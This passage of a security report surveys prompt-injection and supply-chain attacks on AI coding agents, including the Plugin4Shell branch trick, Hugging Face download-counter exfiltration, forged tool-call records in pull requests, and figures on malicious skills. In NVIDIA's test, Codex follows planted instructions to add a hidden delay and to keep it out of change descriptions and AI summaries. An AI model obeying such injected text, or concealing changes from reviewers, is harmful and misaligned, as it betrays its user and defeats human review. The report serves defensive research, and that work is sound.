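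RyotaK also found a route that did not need an app. Anthropic's example triage workflow let any user trigger Claude, and many projects had copied it. The action posted a summary of each run on a public page, so an attacker could get Claude to include the job's token in the summary and read it there. That token could not change code, but it could edit other people's issues. The attacker could then wait until a trusted user mentioned Claude in an issue, and alter the issue before Claude read it. Claude would treat the altered text as the trusted user's, in a workflow with access to a much more powerful token.

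This second route depended on timing and on a trusted user asking Claude for help. Anthropic closed it by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. It had fixed the app check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported the flaw, but the other problems needed several rounds of fixes between February and April as new bypasses emerged. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in total.

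RyotaK still advises against opening the action to all users, even if it has few permissions. The report's main evidence is around 50 separate vulnerabilities that RyotaK reported to Anthropic, which allowed attackers to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. The number reflects one skilled researcher's persistence, and other agents might look no better under the same scrutiny. Still, it suggests that nobody should rely on that permission system as the only barrier between untrusted text and a valuable secret.

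### Separations that failed in the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested each agent in its default configuration against its vendor's own repository. Each vendor had tried to keep untrusted material away from something valuable but had left a gap in the separation.

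The flaw CVE-2026-54316 defeated Anthropic's attempt to let Claude Code read documentation without letting it send data out. Claude Code's web-fetching tool asks for permission before contacting an unfamiliar site, unless the site is on an approved list. The list included Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish AI models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered the entire domain, including pages an attacker had created, and applied even if the user had restricted the agent's tools.

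An agent can leak data by fetching a page, because its choice of page can carry information. Hugging Face counts a request for certain model files as a download and shows the total publicly. Meged created 64 repositories, one for each character that a secret might contain. His injected text told Claude to request a file from the repository for the secret's first character, then the second, and so on. He could read the secret by watching which counter rose, without Claude sending it as text.

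An attacker would first have to get malicious text into Claude's context and find a secret that Claude could access. These requirements may explain why GitLab lists the flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. Meged found it only after Anthropic fixed his earlier attacks. One of those attacks used an option of an approved command. Claude Code's 23 safety checks treated the option as harmless text, but the command interpreted it as the path of a program to run.

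When Google's Gemini CLI ran without an interactive user, it automatically trusted its workspace, the folder in which the agent works, and loaded settings from it. When a workflow reviews a pull request, that folder may contain a stranger's files, so an attacker could add a settings file to the pull request and have it run commands on the build machine. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces Google's advisory on the flaw, later catalogued as CVE-2026-12537. SafeDep described the same gap in Claude Code's trust check.

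Google had also provided a sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's work, but the commands ran on the host machine before the sandbox started, according to a Novee report quoted by The Hacker News. They also ran without any decision by the model, so training Gemini to resist prompt injection would not have stopped them. The attacker only had to submit files to a project whose workflow ran Gemini CLI on them.

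The advisory covers a second flaw that did involve the model. Google recommended that workflows reading public issues allow only a few safe commands. But Gemini CLI ignored the detailed list in the mode that approves every tool call automatically. A maintainer who followed the advice and allowed only safe commands, such as one that prints text, was therefore allowing any command to run.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives the catalogued flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 under the newest version of the standard scoring system and 7.8 under the previous one. Neither score measures how often attackers use the flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the 24 June entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total, but records no exploitation. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that no widespread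 exploitation had been confirmed when Meged presented his work. There is no public evidence that attackers have used the flaw, though they may have done so unnoticed.

OpenAI's mistake was to let two runs of its agent share a workspace. The first run, which read a public issue, had little authority and could not access the credentials of the more privileged second run. Meged used the issue to make the first run write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run then loaded as trusted guidance. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs.

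### Plugin4Shell: the pin that nobody checked

Developers are often advised to install only reviewed components and to pin the reviewed version. In September 2026 the security company AIR published a way around these precautions for plugins, which it called Plugin4Shell. Its report describes an omission shared by Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

The attack exploits the way Git, the program that manages most repositories, looks up versions. Git identifies each version, or commit, by a hash of 40 letters and digits. It also has branches, names that can point to different commits over time. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace records the hash of the reviewed commit. To install the plugin, the agent downloads the repository and runs Git's command to switch to that hash.

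Nobody can realistically create a different commit with the same hash, but someone who controls the repository can create a branch named with the reviewed commit's 40-character hash and point it to malicious code. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that if the attacker also makes this the default branch, Git can follow the branch instead of the hash. Git then reports success, and the agent installs the malicious code as the reviewed version.

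The agents could have detected the substitution by using Git to get the active commit's hash after switching versions and comparing it with the pinned hash. If the hashes differ, the agent should stop. None of the four agents made that comparison. Gemini CLI fetched the pinned commit in a different way that also involved an ambiguous reference, but the same check would have detected the substitution there too.

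The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and later making it malicious or by taking over someone else's. AIR's earlier SkillJacking research showed that such takeovers happen. The branch-name method also requires the repository to be on a service that allows branch names that look like hashes. Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow them, but GitHub does not.

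The attack requires only that the victim has the plugin installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When the marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, the agent repeats the faulty step and can install the attacker's code without any action by the user. That code has the same access to files and internal systems as the person running the agent.

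AIR calls this the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but RyotaK had already described an attack route from one issue to every project using Anthropic's action. AIR's headline also refers to millions of affected agents. Millions of people plausibly use the four products, but the branch-name method can reach far fewer of them because it requires a plugin hosted outside GitHub. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter and says their users were safe.

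AIR's technical argument does not depend on these claims. A marketplace can review the right commit and publish the right hash, but only the agent can check what arrived on the user's machine. The failure is an ordinary bug in the harness and does not involve the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents after AIR's report. GitHub replied that its own platform blocks the deceptive branch names, but AIR objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it had deprecated the program, and directed users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity does not have the plugin pinning system that the attack exploits. The absence of pinning removes the bug, but does not by itself assure users that they are running a reviewed version.

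### A dependency that writes the agent's instructions

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, tried another way to attack a user through a trusted component. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a small test project, written in the Go programming language, that depended on a malicious library. The library checked for an environment variable that indicated it was running in Codex, and behaved normally anywhere else.

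A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the start of the program and to leave the delay out of every description of the change. Codex followed the instructions. It also added a code comment with an instruction for AI tools that summarise pull requests not to mention the delay.

The attacker has to control a dependency that runs in the agent's environment, but needs the developer only to give the agent a task. NVIDIA acknowledges that controlling a dependency is a demanding prerequisite, because it already lets the attacker run code. OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency.

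OpenAI's view has considerable merit. The library could have edited the program's source files directly. It could also have contained the delay itself, because the finished program includes the library and runs its code. An attacker who only wanted to slow the program down would gain nothing by involving Codex.

Steering the agent makes the change harder to notice. If a library secretly edits a source file, the agent may spot the unexpected line and report it. In NVIDIA's test, the agent made the change itself and had instructions to describe the pull request as the greeting update the developer had requested. A reviewer who trusted the description would have had little reason to look further. Once merged, the delay would remain in the project's own code even after the team removed the library.

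The concealment has limits. The planted instructions directed Codex to insert the delay as the first line of the main function, where anyone reading the code would see it. They also directed it to omit the greeting change, which a reviewer who ran the program would have noticed was missing. A more careful attacker would have kept the requested change and hidden something subtler beside it. NVIDIA tested one toy project and does not report how often Codex followed the instructions, so the experiment cannot show how well the method would work against a real review.

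How much an attacker gains by steering the agent also depends on what the agent can do that the dependency cannot. On a laptop, a package's code usually runs with the same permissions as the agent, so the attacker gains little and OpenAI's argument is strong. The argument is weaker where the build runs in isolation and only the agent's work leaves the environment. NVIDIA ran Codex in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access turned off, and the agent's work left through a pull request. By steering the agent, the malicious library influenced the only output that a person would later accept into the project.

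### Harmful content that arrives at run time

An attacker can also target an agent through a repository that does not contain the harmful commands. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) built an example, described in Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*. The repository had ordinary setup instructions and a Python package designed to fail on first use. The error message included an instruction to run an initialisation command, which started a script.

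The developer only had to ask an agent such as Claude Code to set up the project. The script then looked up a DNS record. DNS translates website names into network addresses, but its records can also store short pieces of text. The attacker controlled the text in this record, and the script executed it as a command. The command opened a connection to the attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

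The final commands are not in the repository, which is why 0DIN describes the harmful content as invisible to code review and to the agent. But a careful reviewer could still find the script, and any script that downloads text and immediately executes it is suspicious. The attacker's main advantage is that they can change the record at any time, so they can keep it harmless while people are examining the project.

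Calling this prompt injection stretches the term a little, because the agent followed setup instructions for a project its user wanted to set up. A person could have made the same mistake. Agents are good at reading an error message and trying the suggested fix, which is usually what their users want. Here, because the agent handled the error itself, the developer lost a chance to ask why the package needed another script.

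0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, instead of judging only the command. That would reveal the suspicious script, but it might not reveal the commands in the DNS record, because the attacker can return one text when the agent checks the record and another when the script runs.

### Patched and unpatched flaws

By early October 2026, the vendors had fixed most of the bugs in their own software. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on 6 October, lists the same fixed versions of Claude Code and Codex as the September reports.

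| Flaw | Fix | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd in Google's Gemini CLI repository | Google changed the workflow | Other projects with the same pattern |
| Comment and Control | No advisory or CVE reported in April 2026 | Unclear, as users have no official notice to check |
| RoguePilot | Patched by Microsoft | None reported |
| Claude Code's GitHub action | Version 1.0.94 | Workflows that let any user trigger Claude with secrets in reach |
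| CVE-2026-54316 | Claude Code 2.1.163 | Older versions that users update by hand |
| CVE-2026-12537 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1; GitHub action 0.1.22 | Older versions, and workflows that wrongly mark a folder as trusted |
| Shared workspace at OpenAI | Separate jobs | Other workflows built the same way |
| Plugin4Shell | Claude Code 2.1.179; Codex 0.146.0 | Copilot with plugins hosted outside GitHub; all versions of Gemini CLI |
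| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack | None reported; OpenAI saw little added risk | Projects with a compromised dependency |
| 0DIN's repository | No single bug to fix | Agents that run setup scripts from unfamiliar projects |

Some fixes require work by each project. Google's patch for CVE-2026-12537 stopped Gemini CLI from trusting folders automatically, so maintainers had to decide which of their workflows handled only trusted files. A maintainer who marks every folder as trusted to fix a broken job restores much of the original risk. Projects that copied Anthropic's example triage workflow also have to check their own settings, because updating the action does not change those settings.

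Pinning can delay these fixes. Google's action fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most projects received the patch automatically, while those that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves. However, automatic updates also allowed Plugin4Shell to replace a plugin without the user's involvement. A team that pins its agent's version gains time to examine each release, but has to watch for security fixes and install them promptly.

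## Surveys of workflows, skills and tool servers

In 2026, researchers found exploitable flaws in about 4% of the public GitHub workflows with AI components that they examined, and risky settings in about 15% of the public agent setups they examined. Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.1% to 20%, mostly because surveyors counted different things.

### Workflows that pass strangers' text to a model

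Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for workflows in which an outsider's text can steer a language model. Their tool, TaintAWI, uses taint analysis, an established technique that marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through a program to see which operations it can reach. TaintAWI marks text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, a comment or a branch name, and follows it through the workflow file, including where one job passes a value to another.

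The tool reports two patterns. In one, the text enters the prompt of an agent that can itself run commands or change the repository, as at Cline. In the other, the text enters a model's prompt and a later step of the workflow acts on the model's answer. A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository had both. It gave Codex the title and text of each new issue and asked for suitable labels, and a second job applied the labels Codex returned.

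Software cannot trace how one sentence in a prompt affects a model's answer. TaintAWI therefore treats the whole answer as influenced by an outsider if the prompt contains any of the outsider's text, which will sometimes overstate the risk. It then removes paths that an outsider cannot trigger, for instance because the workflow runs only for approved users. It does not count an instruction to ignore prompt injection as a safeguard.

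Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. In 881 of them, an outsider's text could reach a sensitive point, but 362 of these had an effective access check. TaintAWI reported the remaining 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand, judged 496 exploitable (3.7% of all workflows) and rejected 23 as false alarms.

The number of missed cases is less certain. The researchers ran four other scanners, took 100 alerts from each that TaintAWI had not raised, and found 13 real flaws among the 400. If that rate held for all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed about 190 workflows, or fewer if the scanners' alerts overlap. The share of exploitable workflows could then be around 5%, not counting any that all the tools missed.

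"Exploitable" covers very different consequences. In 391 of the 496 cases, the attacker could influence changes on GitHub, such as labels, comments or edits, and in 307, a shell command or another tool. These categories overlap, and they don't distinguish a workflow that holds a publishing token from one that can only mislabel an issue. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths would be hard to exploit in practice, because a secret is missing or the workflow fails when it runs.

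Some of the projects may hardly be in use. Of the 343 previously unreported flaws, the researchers prioritised 187 in repositories that had at least one GitHub star or a successful workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories that had neither. More than half of the 187 were in repositories that offered no private way to report a vulnerability. The researchers reported 85 cases and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24.

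The share of exploitable workflows differed greatly between components. GitHub's ai-inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer, accounted for 393 of the 496 confirmed cases. That is nearly half of the 795 workflows in the sample that used it. Anthropic's Claude Code action appeared in 5,212 workflows, of which only 13, about one in 400, were confirmed as exploitable. Claude's action checks by default who triggered it, whereas ai-inference has no such check.

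That default probably explains much of the gap, but the two components also do different jobs. Several of the maintainers who replied had a summary.yml file that passed new issues to ai-inference, which suggests many projects copied the same example. The kind of flaw that exposed Cline, in which the agent itself can act on a stranger's text, was much rarer. Wang and colleagues confirmed it in 103 workflows, or 0.8% of the sample.

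### Configuration files and tool servers

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examines the files that configure coding agents, including skills, hooks, permission settings and the declarations that tell an agent which MCP servers to start. The team, mostly from the software company Red Hat, began with 9,295 candidate repositories and kept 3,171 for its September 2026 analysis. Of these, 2,660 were setups that combined at least two kinds of component, and 511 were collections of skills.

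The team found at least one of three risky settings in 409 setups (15.4%). The most common was an MCP server package without a fixed version, which appeared in 260 setups, or 24.5% of those that configured any MCP server. A compromised release of such a package could reach the project the next time an agent started the server. In 101 setups, a skill approved a broad set of tools in advance, and in 67 the settings let the agent run whole classes of commands, such as any Python program, without asking.

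These findings do not show that an attack took place. An unpinned server does no harm until someone publishes a bad release, and a developer may deliberately grant broad permissions to an agent in a sandbox. Kapner and colleagues did not measure what happens when the agents run.

The researchers checked their scanner against a separately written program, whose results matched almost 99% of the findings it could check. But both programs wrongly treated blanket approval of a file-search command as permission to run any program, because the command has an option for starting other programs. Claude Code's documentation excludes that option from blanket approval, so the count was too high and the team removed 62 findings. One of the researchers also reviewed the results by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the labels, but with only 70.7% in the disputed cases that a language model had decided.

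The choice of rules affected the result more than these corrections did. With its original 31 rules, the scanner flagged 25.5% of setups. With the team's final six, three of which cover missing or badly formatted fields, it flagged 17.9%. The sample also over-represents repositories that advertise agent tools and leaves out 1,633 that contained only instruction files, so the 15.4% figure is not a rate for all projects that use coding agents. Nobody knows how many risky settings the scanner missed.

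Configuration files show how a project starts a tool server, but not what the server does. If the server runs locally, a reviewer can at least download the package and inspect its contents. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, where the user cannot inspect the deployed code and the operator can change it at any time, so pinning a package version offers no protection.

### How many skills are malicious

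Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough confirmation in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community catalogues of skills hosted on GitHub. They used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to identify 4,287 suspicious skills. They then ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and 762 showed a warning sign, such as contacting an undocumented website.

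Two reviewers then independently examined the code and the logs, and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A skill counted as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and showed signs that its author intended this.

This figure is a minimum because each test lasted at most 60 seconds and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that the tests had missed. Applied to all the unconfirmed candidates, that rate would add nearly 80 malicious skills and raise the share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. These skills could include many more attacks or very few, since a dormant trigger does not prove harm.

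In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) reached a similar figure with a method that needs less computation. A small language model identifies the passages that attract most of its attention, and a larger model judges only those. For comparison, the researchers also had the larger model read each skill in full. Among 134,934 skills from the marketplaces LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh, they confirmed 131 as malicious, or just under 0.1%. This figure is also a minimum, because the attention-based method found only 11 of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test and does not target separate script files.

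Other surveys of ClawHub, which distributes skills for the OpenClaw agent, produced much higher figures. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, analysed 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk in early February. They confirmed by hand that 76 (1.9%) were malicious, while their scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 (13.4%). Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, gathered 703 malicious ClawHub skills, and two researchers checked each one. They started from skills already named in security reports and searched for related ones, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

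The highest figure comes from Cisco. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's statement in March that a campaign called ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry.

| Source | Marketplace | Skills examined | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, ClawHub, Skills.sh | 134,934 | 131 confirmed | 0.10% |
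| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 confirmed | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub | 3,984 | 534 flagged as critical | 13.4% |
| Cisco, cited by Ou and colleagues | ClawHub | Not given | Over 800 claimed | About 20% |
| Guo and colleagues | ClawHub | No total | 703 confirmed | None |

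### Why the estimates differ

Differences between marketplaces explain only part of the range, because the figures for ClawHub alone span nearly all of it. Etteib and colleagues collected 30,228 skills there and confirmed that 48 (0.16%) were malicious.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the date. If 800 skills made up 20% of ClawHub, the registry held about 4,000, which is close to the number Snyk counted on 3 February. Guo and colleagues later put it at over 64,000. The same 800 skills would be 2.6% of the ClawHub collection that Etteib and colleagues scanned, and little more than 1% of the larger total. Removals lower later counts further. The 20% figure may therefore have been roughly right for a short period when a single campaign flooded a small registry. The 703 confirmed samples make that more plausible, since they show that hundreds of malicious skills had been on ClawHub. But the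 figure is badly misleading as a description of skill marketplaces in general.

Another large difference comes from whether studies confirmed what their scanners flagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so the true number of malicious skills in their sample is probably between 76 and 534. Scanner alerts alone are a poor basis for an estimate when malicious skills are rare, because false alarms can outnumber real attacks. Guo and colleagues ran several scanners on 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they assumed to be harmless. Snyk's scanner flagged 82 (2%), and Cisco's model-based scanner flagged 1,465 (37%). Even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms in a collection the size of Liu and colleagues', which had 157 confirmed attacks.

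Snyk and Cisco both make skill scanners, and Snyk's report recommends Snyk's own. The report states that the scanner's critical checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. This is a weak test, because Snyk had found those skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged. The test for false alarms is more informative but small. The critical checks flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh.

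Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 80 as security-testing tools, which can attack other systems but do not target the person who installs them. Their two reviewers could not settle another 121. The reported precision of 83% excludes both groups. The 131 skills confirmed as malicious are 36% of the 359.

Most surveys count skills rather than attackers, and one attacker can publish dozens of near-copies. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, using the same template to imitate a different brand each time. Without that publisher, the malicious share falls to 0.07%. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 569 of the 703 skills came from two accounts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again whenever it reappeared under another name or author.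 Some skills also appear in more than one study, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

### Conventional malware in a new wrapper

The 703 ClawHub samples are the largest confirmed collection. In 607 of them (86.3%), the skill offered an ordinary function but required the user or agent to first install a supposed helper program that was malware. Over a third of the samples targeted cryptocurrency, and others stole credentials or files. Guo and colleagues point out that malicious packages have long done the same things, and describe the dominant pattern as conventional malware delivered in a new way. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it, while these skills presented the harmful step as part of the agent's task.

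VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, detected 87.9% of the ClawHub samples but only 21.6% of the full test set, which includes thousands of artificial examples and many attacks written purely as instructions. This supports the description of the real samples as conventional, although antivirus companies may have learned to recognise them from the same public reports that led the researchers to them.

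Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself in a way that has no equivalent in ordinary packages. One rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose, including spreading the same instructions to other agents. Another added a session-start hook so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code. Miasma later used the same mechanism.

Other surveys seem to contradict this result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their 76 confirmed cases. Liu and colleagues traced 84.2% of the harmful elements they found to the skills' main instruction files rather than to separate scripts. Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the same content. A line that tells the agent to download and run a helper program is an instruction, so one researcher may class it as prompt injection and another as malware delivery.

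When Liu and colleagues grouped skills by technique, their results looked more like those from ClawHub. Of the 157 skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's existing instructions, while only 16 tried to override those instructions without downloading and running outside code. Etteib and colleagues designed their method to find harmful instructions, yet 69 of the 82 disguised skills they confirmed were mainly meant to steal secrets or run malicious installers.

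Most known attackers wanted the same credentials and access as before and used skills as a new place to leave an installation command, so claims that skills have created a whole new class of malware are exaggerated. Defenders can use what they already know about malicious downloads, publishers who reuse the same template, and fake brands.

The 1.7% figure probably understates how much is new, because it measures the output of a few prolific publishers more than the variety of attackers. In Liu and colleagues' data, at least 14 of the 16 skills that overrode the agent's instructions came from outside the one large template operation, and they made up about a fifth of the 72 skills outside it. The ClawHub collection also began with public reports of malicious skills, and investigators are more likely to notice a known malicious program than a few harmful sentences.

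Liu and colleagues describe an email skill whose instructions told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages without asking or telling the user. The skill needed no malicious program because the agent used its normal ability to send email, so an antivirus scan of the skill's files would have had little to detect.

### Exposure, downloads and harm

People install some skills far more often than others, so a developer's chance of installing a malicious skill can differ from the share of malicious skills in a marketplace. Evidence from Skills.sh suggests that popular skills are safer than the average listing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in its top 100, and Etteib and colleagues flagged none of the 2,512 skills they collected there. But popularity doesn't guarantee safety. The Snyk team saw malicious skills with high download counts before their removal,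 and warns that publishers can inflate those counts.

Many harmless skills also expose their users to attacks by others. In Snyk's scan, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched material from outside sources, such as web pages or social media posts, where a stranger could place a prompt injection. Users often want the skill to do this. A smaller group, 2.9%, depended on outside files that can control the agent's behaviour and can change after a review, like the DNS record in 0DIN's example. An attacker can also take over a skill's repository, as AIR's SkillJacking research showed. A one-time survey would record such a skill as harmless if the file or repository changed afterwards.

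Usage figures do not measure the number of victims. The 440 repositories with exploitable workflows had about 421,000 GitHub stars in total, but a star only shows that someone liked or bookmarked a project. An attack on one of those workflows might affect only its maintainers, or it might reach every user if the workflow could publish a release. Downloads are a closer measure of exposure but, as with the altered Cline release, they do not show how many users were harmed.

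None of these surveys counts the people who lost credentials or money. Liu and colleagues showed that skills would steal fake credentials in a test environment, and the catalogues removed all 157 skills the team reported. Neither fact shows how many people had already installed the skills. Marketplace operators have better evidence, and could estimate how many users were at risk by comparing data such as download logs and user reports with known malicious versions.

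## Controlled experiments on injected text and package choice

Published success rates for prompt injection against agents range from 0.2% to 100%. The experiments differ in where the researchers placed the malicious text, how much they worked on its wording, and what the agent could do without asking for permission. Other experiments measure how often language models recommend packages that do not exist. In a 2026 test of five models, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist.

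### Commands planted in rule files

In an early large test, *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added malicious instructions to five rule files, which are instruction files that developers often download from the internet. They then asked the agent to refactor (reorganise) a project according to the rules. Their 314 attacks covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and ranged from listing a machine's settings to creating user accounts. The team removed openly hostile words and presented each attack as a compulsory debugging step.

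The agents had permission to run any command without approval, a setting the team considers common among developers. These are the results for one TypeScript project:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

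The paper's headline figure of 84% applies only to Cursor's automatic mode, which followed the malicious instructions in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases across five projects. Claude and Gemini both followed them less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness matters as well as the model. Claude followed them less often than Gemini in one editor and more often in the other.

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command resembling the intended one. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. In Cursor's automatic mode, attacks that only gathered information about the machine or project succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 56% for attacks that sent data out.

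The design favoured the attacker, because an agent is supposed to follow a rule file but has no such reason to obey an issue filed by a stranger. The result also depended heavily on how the malicious text was framed. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded with each of five versions of the developer's request. But when the team weakened the framing of the malicious text, one weakened version never worked and another worked once. A tester who tried only those two might have concluded that the agent was safe.

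### Newer models and tailored attacks

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did far better against a standard set of attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle email, bank payments and similar tasks. Only about two of the benchmark's 935 existing injection attacks (0.2%) succeeded against an agent with no added defences. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, which teaches it to separate instructions from data.

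This result shows strong resistance to stock attacks. Nobody reworded the 935 attacks after seeing how GPT-5.2 responded, and developers can train their models against attacks that are already public. The tasks also did not involve writing software.

Attacks tailored to coding agents still worked often in 2026. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a GitHub repository at an address that models tend to give by mistake for librepods, a popular project. They then asked several coding agents to copy librepods, 20 times in each of eight set-ups. The agents fetched the planted repository in 89 of the 160 runs. In 55 of those 89, they also followed the planted instructions, for example by running the researchers' script.

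In one set-up, Cursor with GPT-5.2 Codex fetched the planted repository seven times and followed the instructions four times. GPT-5.2 Codex is a coding version of the model that had resisted almost all the AgentDojo attacks. In tests with planted skills, the assistant OpenClaw did what the attacker wanted in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the type of attack. With Claude Opus 4.6, it did so in eight of ten runs for each type of attack.

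These percentages are imprecise because each set-up had only 10 or 20 runs. Seven successes in 20, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 57%. Neither paper repeats the 2025 rule-file test on newer models, so the results cannot show how far rates have fallen on the same task. But they suggest that an attacker now gains little by copying a well-known injection, and considerably more by writing one for a particular agent and checking that it works.

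### Forged data in a pull request

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, by forging facts that the agent relies on while it works on its user's task. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection.

The attack exploits how tools present information to a model. When an agent reads a GitHub issue, the tool returns a record of each comment, with punctuation separating the author's name from the text. These two fields have different integrity levels because GitHub supplies the name, while a stranger may have written the text. The attacker writes a comment containing similar punctuation, followed by what looks like a second comment from one of the project's maintainers.

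Ordinary software would not mistake forged fields for real ones, because the tool marks the attacker's punctuation as part of the text. A language model does not apply strict rules when it reads the format, so it can accept anything that looks close enough. In tests of six models on records in JSON, a common data format, forged fields misled the models in 31% to 43% of cases. Replacing the quotation marks with dollar signs lowered the success rate on GPT-5.2 only from 41.8% to 38.8%. Incomplete forged records succeeded less often, in 12% to 20% of cases.

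For pull requests, the researchers forged a record of the agent's own work. A developer asks the agent to review a proposed change and merge it, meaning add it to the project, if it is safe. Normally the agent reads the description, fetches and examines the changed code, and then decides. The attacker submits malicious code with a description that imitates the record of a completed tool call, in which the agent fetched the code and received a harmless change. The model reviews the harmless version and sends the harness a command to merge the malicious code.

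The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The paper presents it as a demonstration and reports success rates only for other tasks. All three agents asked the developer for approval before merging, but they based their explanation on the forged review. A developer who opened the code could still have spotted the attack. The attacker has to know the format the harness uses to mark tool calls. The researchers tricked the models into revealing these formats, but they say this does not always work.

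Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo. These succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.2 agent 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for injected instructions. Not all the successful attacks led to a dangerous action. In some, a fake entry in a list of transactions only made the agent report the wrong total.

A defence that looks for foreign instructions can miss these attacks because they may contain none. The pull request's description contains what appears to be a tool's name and some harmless code, both normal in an agent's working record. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 forged-data attacks. Checking whether the agent is still doing what its user asked also helps little, because the user did ask it to review and merge the change. One such check allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. However, the harness has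 its own record of the calls it made, so ordinary software could detect that the agent never fetched the code.

### Invented package names

A model can also recommend a dangerous package without any manipulation. Language models sometimes produce plausible names for packages that do not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name, publishes malicious code under it, and waits for a model to recommend the package to someone who installs it. PromptMink's operators instead advertised packages that already existed.

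In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from install commands in the output and asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then compared the names with lists from npm and from PyPI, Python's main registry.

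The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these mentions were of packages that did not exist. This is a share of package mentions, not of programs. The 13 open-source models averaged 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI.

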